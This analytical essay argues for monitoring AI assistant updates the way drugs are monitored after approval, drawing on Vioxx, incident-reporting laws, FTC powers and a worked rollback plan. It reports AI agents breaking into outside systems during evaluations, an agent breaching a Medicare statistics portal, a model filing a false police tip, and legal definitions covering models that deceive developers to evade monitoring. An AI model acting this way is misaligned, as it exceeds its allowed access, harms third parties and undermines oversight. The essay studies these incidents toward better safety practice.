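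Only three of the 222 products were withdrawn for safety reasons, so these figures mostly show that doctors began using drugs before they knew enough about the risks. The result also depends on what researchers count. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* included ordinary label warnings and found safety actions for 36 of 52 cancer drugs, a median of 2.2 years after approval. Some harms take much longer to confirm. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* summarises an older study that put a drug's chance of a new boxed warning or withdrawal at 20% over 25 years.

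### Vioxx and the problem of common harms

The arthritis painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, raised the risk of heart attacks. The FDA approved it in May 1999, and its maker, Merck, withdrew it in September 2004. Many people who took it were old enough to be at risk of a heart attack anyway, so doctors had little reason to suspect the drug when a patient had one, and individual reports could not establish whether the drug increased the risk.

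In 2000, a trial of about 8,000 patients found that those taking Vioxx had several times as many heart attacks as those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. But the trial had no placebo group, and Merck argued that naproxen had protected the patients who took it. The FDA added information about the heart risk to the label in 2002, and the drug stayed on sale.

Merck found that Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes while running a trial to see whether the drug prevented growths in the bowel. The trial randomly assigned 2,586 people to Vioxx or a placebo. Heart attacks, strokes and similar events occurred at a rate of 1.50 per 100 patients a year with Vioxx and 0.78 with placebo, or one extra event a year for about every 140 people taking the drug. Graham and colleagues (2005) estimated from Californian health records that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious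 heart disease in the United States.

Jüni and colleagues (2004) pooled the available trials and concluded that the risk was clear by the end of 2000. If they are right, better detection would not have been enough, because someone also had to combine the evidence and act on it.

An assistant that made people slightly more depressed would present the same difficulty. Requiring follow-up does not guarantee a useful comparison. *Analysis of Mandatory Post‐Marketing Surveillance Studies Supports Revised Regulatory Requirements in Korea* examined 24 studies that companies had to run after their drugs were approved. None had a comparison group, so they could not show whether the drugs had made any harm more common.

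### What a developer can and cannot see

An AI developer starts with better data than the FDA does. It can usually log every message and reply, along with the model version that produced each reply. It can choose at random which users get an update, so those who get it and those who don't are comparable from the start. It can also withdraw the update within a day.

Complete logs are useful only if someone searches them for the right thing. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published by Anthropic nine days later, reports that Anthropic reviewed its own records because of the disclosure and found three cases in which Claude had entered other organisations' systems during tests.

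That first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set in which Claude also had internet access. In August, staff found that set while preparing material for METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the wider search that followed, in which an automated scan of roughly 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Anthropic had held the evidence of the January break-in for about seven months before finding it, and a slight increase in flattery would be harder to search for than an internet address.

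Logs also end when the user closes the app. Follow-up surveys and links to health records could show some of what happens afterward, but the people worst affected may be the least likely to volunteer.

The comparison group also disappears when the update reaches everyone. If signs of distress rise in December, the cause might be the update or the season. The developer can keep a comparison group by leaving a small random set of users on the old version for a few months, an arrangement engineers call a holdback. Drug companies can rarely do anything as simple once a drug is on sale.

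Outsiders can't examine the logs unless the developer lets them. A system modelled on Sentinel could let them query the logs without collecting millions of private conversations in a government database. A regulator or approved researcher could send each developer the same question, such as how often its assistant recommended more than a safe dose of paracetamol. The developer would run the search and return counts for each version of the assistant. An auditor would have to check some of the searches, because the developer has an interest in low numbers.

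### Reporting deadlines in California, New York and Europe

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident". California gives developers 15 days after discovering one to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's deadline, from January 2027, is 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has happened or has enough facts to reasonably believe one has. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) points out that California's duty applies only once an incident has definitely taken place. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

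The text published by the New York State Senate lists four kinds of incident, and California's are much the same:

- someone gets unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

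The second kind covers only harm that meets the threshold given earlier, such as more than 50 deaths in a single incident, and that comes about in one of three ways. The model must have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. An assistant whose flattery led 60 people to make fatal decisions would therefore probably not qualify, even if all 60 deaths counted as one incident.

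The European Union's AI Act covers more, requiring developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", including death or serious harm to one person's health, even if the model caused it indirectly. The EU's voluntary code of practice gives signatories 10 days to make a first report of a death and 15 days for serious harm to health, including mental health. These rules could have applied if the April 2025 update had contributed to one user's psychotic episode.

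None of the three sets of rules clearly requires developers to report a behaviour update that slightly harms many people. American device law offers a better model, because it requires manufacturers to report a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again, even if it hurt nobody the first time. An equivalent rule for assistants could require developers to report when their tests show that an update has made a named behaviour worse by more than an agreed margin, even if nobody has been shown to be harmed.

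New York also lets members of the public report incidents. Its office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. State law exempts the developers' reports from public records requests. According to California Agency Reports, California's first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027. New York's is due a year later. Researchers can look up reports of a drug's side effects as they arrive, but they will get only anonymised totals of AI incidents, once a year.

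### How long the 2026 disclosures took

Two incidents from summer 2026 have precise enough dates to show how long reporting takes when no deadline is enforced, though neither involved a consumer using an assistant.

On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing "billions" of past runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs the portal, on 10 September. The company said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

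On 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It filled in a Philadelphia police form about an unsolved murder and falsely claimed to remember someone who matched a description. Its instructions prohibited logging in and entering personal data but did not mention forms, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The tip went to spam and never reached homicide investigators. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October.

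| Incident | Until the company found it | From then until it told the organisation affected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days | 83 days |
| False police tip (Anthropic) | 72 days | 9 days | 81 days |

The Philadelphia police called the delay unacceptable. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and said it should have handled its response better. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic judged that the cases it reported, including this one, had minimal real-world effects.

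Neither New York's law, which sets a 72-hour limit for reports, nor California's, which allows 15 days, would clearly have covered either incident. Both also require reports to go to a state office, not to the organisation whose system the model entered. If New York's limit had applied to telling the organisations affected, Australia would have known by 15 August and Philadelphia by 1 October. California's limit would have given Australia its warning two weeks earlier but made no difference in Philadelphia.

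Most of the delay came before the company knew about the problem. A deadline that starts at discovery doesn't shorten that part of the delay, and it gives developers a reason not to look hard for faults. A rule should therefore also require developers to search regularly for named faults and to publish how long each incident went unnoticed.

An agency that receives reports about assistants would also need staff on duty to read them and the power to pass warnings on quickly. OpenAI had written to an inbox for tips from the public, and Services Australia's security team did not see the email for almost 36 hours. The Prime Minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

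### Proposals for AI adverse event reports

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposes combining mandatory reports from organisations with voluntary ones and reports from the public. These sources would complement one another, because a developer can count how often a fault occurs, while a user's family may be the only people who know what happened to the user afterwards. *Adverse Event Reporting for AI*, a Stanford brief (Gailmard, Spence and Ho, 2025), argues that the government could build such a system in steps, without first creating a large new agency.

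The existing public collections rely heavily on news stories. The AI Incident Database, for example, is useful for showing what can go wrong, but it can't be used to calculate how often, because journalists write about a death much more often than about a thousand people who received poor advice on a rash.

A useful report would identify the exact version of the assistant, as a device report identifies the model of a pacemaker. It would also include the date, whether memory was on, a description of the harm and, with the user's consent, the conversation. The agency could then ask the developer to replay the user's messages many times through both the old and the new version. Drug investigators sometimes learn whether a drug caused a symptom by seeing whether the symptom fades when the patient stops taking the drug. A replay can show whether the update made the dangerous answer more likely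 without exposing anyone to the risk again, though it can't show what caused an illness.

Voluntary reports about assistants would probably have the same gaps as reports about drugs, or worse ones. A doctor may not ask a patient about chatbots, and many people would be ashamed to describe what they had told one. Reports would be most useful for discovering new kinds of harm, which the developer could then measure in its logs.

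### Lawsuits and the Federal Trade Commission

Lawsuits can reveal what a company would not publish. The Raines' complaint against OpenAI alleges that the company's own systems flagged 377 of their son's messages for self-harm content. If that is correct, the monitoring detected the warning signs, but nobody acted on them. OpenAI announced parental controls a week after the family sued.

Courts are a poor substitute for monitoring, though. It is hard to prove what caused an injury, and a case can take years. In 2007, three years after Vioxx left the market, Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the claims over the drug. Someone who received slightly worse advice from an assistant for a month has no claim worth bringing alone.

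The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act for consumers as a group. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. The agency asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Axios later reported that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The investigation could give officials access to internal records, which ordinary monitoring does not provide, but by early December it had produced no public findings.

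The FTC's authority fits slight, widespread harm better than the state incident laws do. The agency can act against a practice that causes substantial injury if consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury and benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. Under the agency's 1980 policy statement on unfairness, a small harm to a large number of people can be substantial, but emotional harm alone ordinarily isn't enough. The FTC would therefore have a stronger case against an update that led people to waste money or stop treatment than against one that left them a little lonelier. It could also charge a company with deception for advertising its assistant as honest while knowing that an update had made the assistant flatter people.

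### A monitoring plan for one update

Suppose a developer with 800 million weekly users wants to make its assistant warmer. The update has passed its 30-day test and goes into provisional release to a random 10% of users. Another random 2% keep the old version throughout the 90-day study and for three months after any full release. This comparison group of 16 million people is large enough to detect a 10% increase in signs of suicidal planning, even with the imperfect classifier described earlier.

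Each day the developer scores 2,000 conversations about stopping a medicine from each group, using no more than one conversation per person. A language model does the scoring, and clinicians check a sample. The old version gives a bad answer in 4% of cases. With daily checks for 30 days, the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors would produce too many false alarms. The Bonferroni correction raises it to 3.14, so the developer can distinguish a rise from chance when it exceeds:

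$$3.14\,\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Here *p* is the old version's failure rate, and *n* is the number of conversations scored so far in each group.

| Day | Conversations scored per group | Smallest rise that counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 1.9 percentage points |
| 7 | 14,000 | 0.7 points |
| 30 | 60,000 | 0.4 points |

If the update doubled the failure rate to 8%, the developer would almost certainly know after one day. A rise of half a percentage point would take two weeks or more to confirm. By day 30 the test can detect differences too small to justify a rollback, so the plan needs a limit based on harm as well as a statistical one. For the harm limit, it uses the one-point margin from the release test.

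| Signal | How often the developer checks | When it stops adding users | When it rolls back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad answers about stopping medicines | Daily | The rise is greater than chance would explain | The rise also exceeds one point |
| Signs of suicidal planning | Weekly | The classifier shows a rise greater than chance would explain | Clinicians confirm a rise of a tenth or more |
| Volunteers' satisfaction with their social lives | Days 30, 60 and 90 | The updated group scores lower by more than chance would explain | The gap reaches 0.2 standard deviations |
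| Reports of severe harm | As they arrive | One transcript shows the assistant encouraging the harm | Replays show that the new version repeats the fault much more often than the old one |

Only the first signal triggers an automatic rollback. The developer writes the threshold for it into the software before release, so nobody has to argue for withdrawal against colleagues who like the new version. For the other signals, a false alarm is more likely or the evidence needs interpretation, so a named clinician and a named executive decide within 24 hours whether to roll back. The executive alone cannot overrule the clinician to keep the update in use.

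When a signal crosses either threshold, the developer tells companies that build products on the model the same day and the regulator within 72 hours. It publishes a short explanation within a week. The developer can also find everyone who received a particular bad answer, while a drug company has difficulty finding everyone who took a particular drug. If the assistant told 3,000 people to take a dangerous dose, each should get a correction within hours, even before the developer understands the cause.

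If the update is good, the holdback would keep it from 16 million people for months. Urgent safety fixes should reach both groups, and the developer could shrink the old-version group once the 90-day results are in. A small developer could not match these numbers and would have to rely more on reading conversations and on results pooled from other products that use the same model.

### When rollback hurts users

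Withdrawing a version can itself cause harm. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users in August 2025, then removed it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 with two weeks' notice. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, but that could be several hundred thousand people.

Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 social media posts from users who had campaigned to keep GPT-4o. Some had built their work around it, and others described it as a companion. Having no choice made them angrier. People who post in a campaign are not typical users, and the posts don't show how many suffered lasting distress.

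Users of the companion app Replika had reacted similarly in February 2023, when the company removed erotic role play from the app. De Freitas and colleagues (2024) found that users felt their companion's identity had changed, and that many mourned the loss. A safety measure can therefore distress the people it is meant to protect.

Users' attachment can grow over weeks, as it did in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, which is another reason to find faults early. If a developer withdraws a version after two days, few users will have become attached to it. After six months, the developer should treat withdrawal as a change with its own risks and monitor users for several weeks afterwards. If the fault is not urgent, the developer could withdraw the version from randomly chosen groups a few days apart. Comparing users who have lost the version with those who still have it would show whether the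 withdrawal is causing distress and whether the remaining groups need more notice or support.
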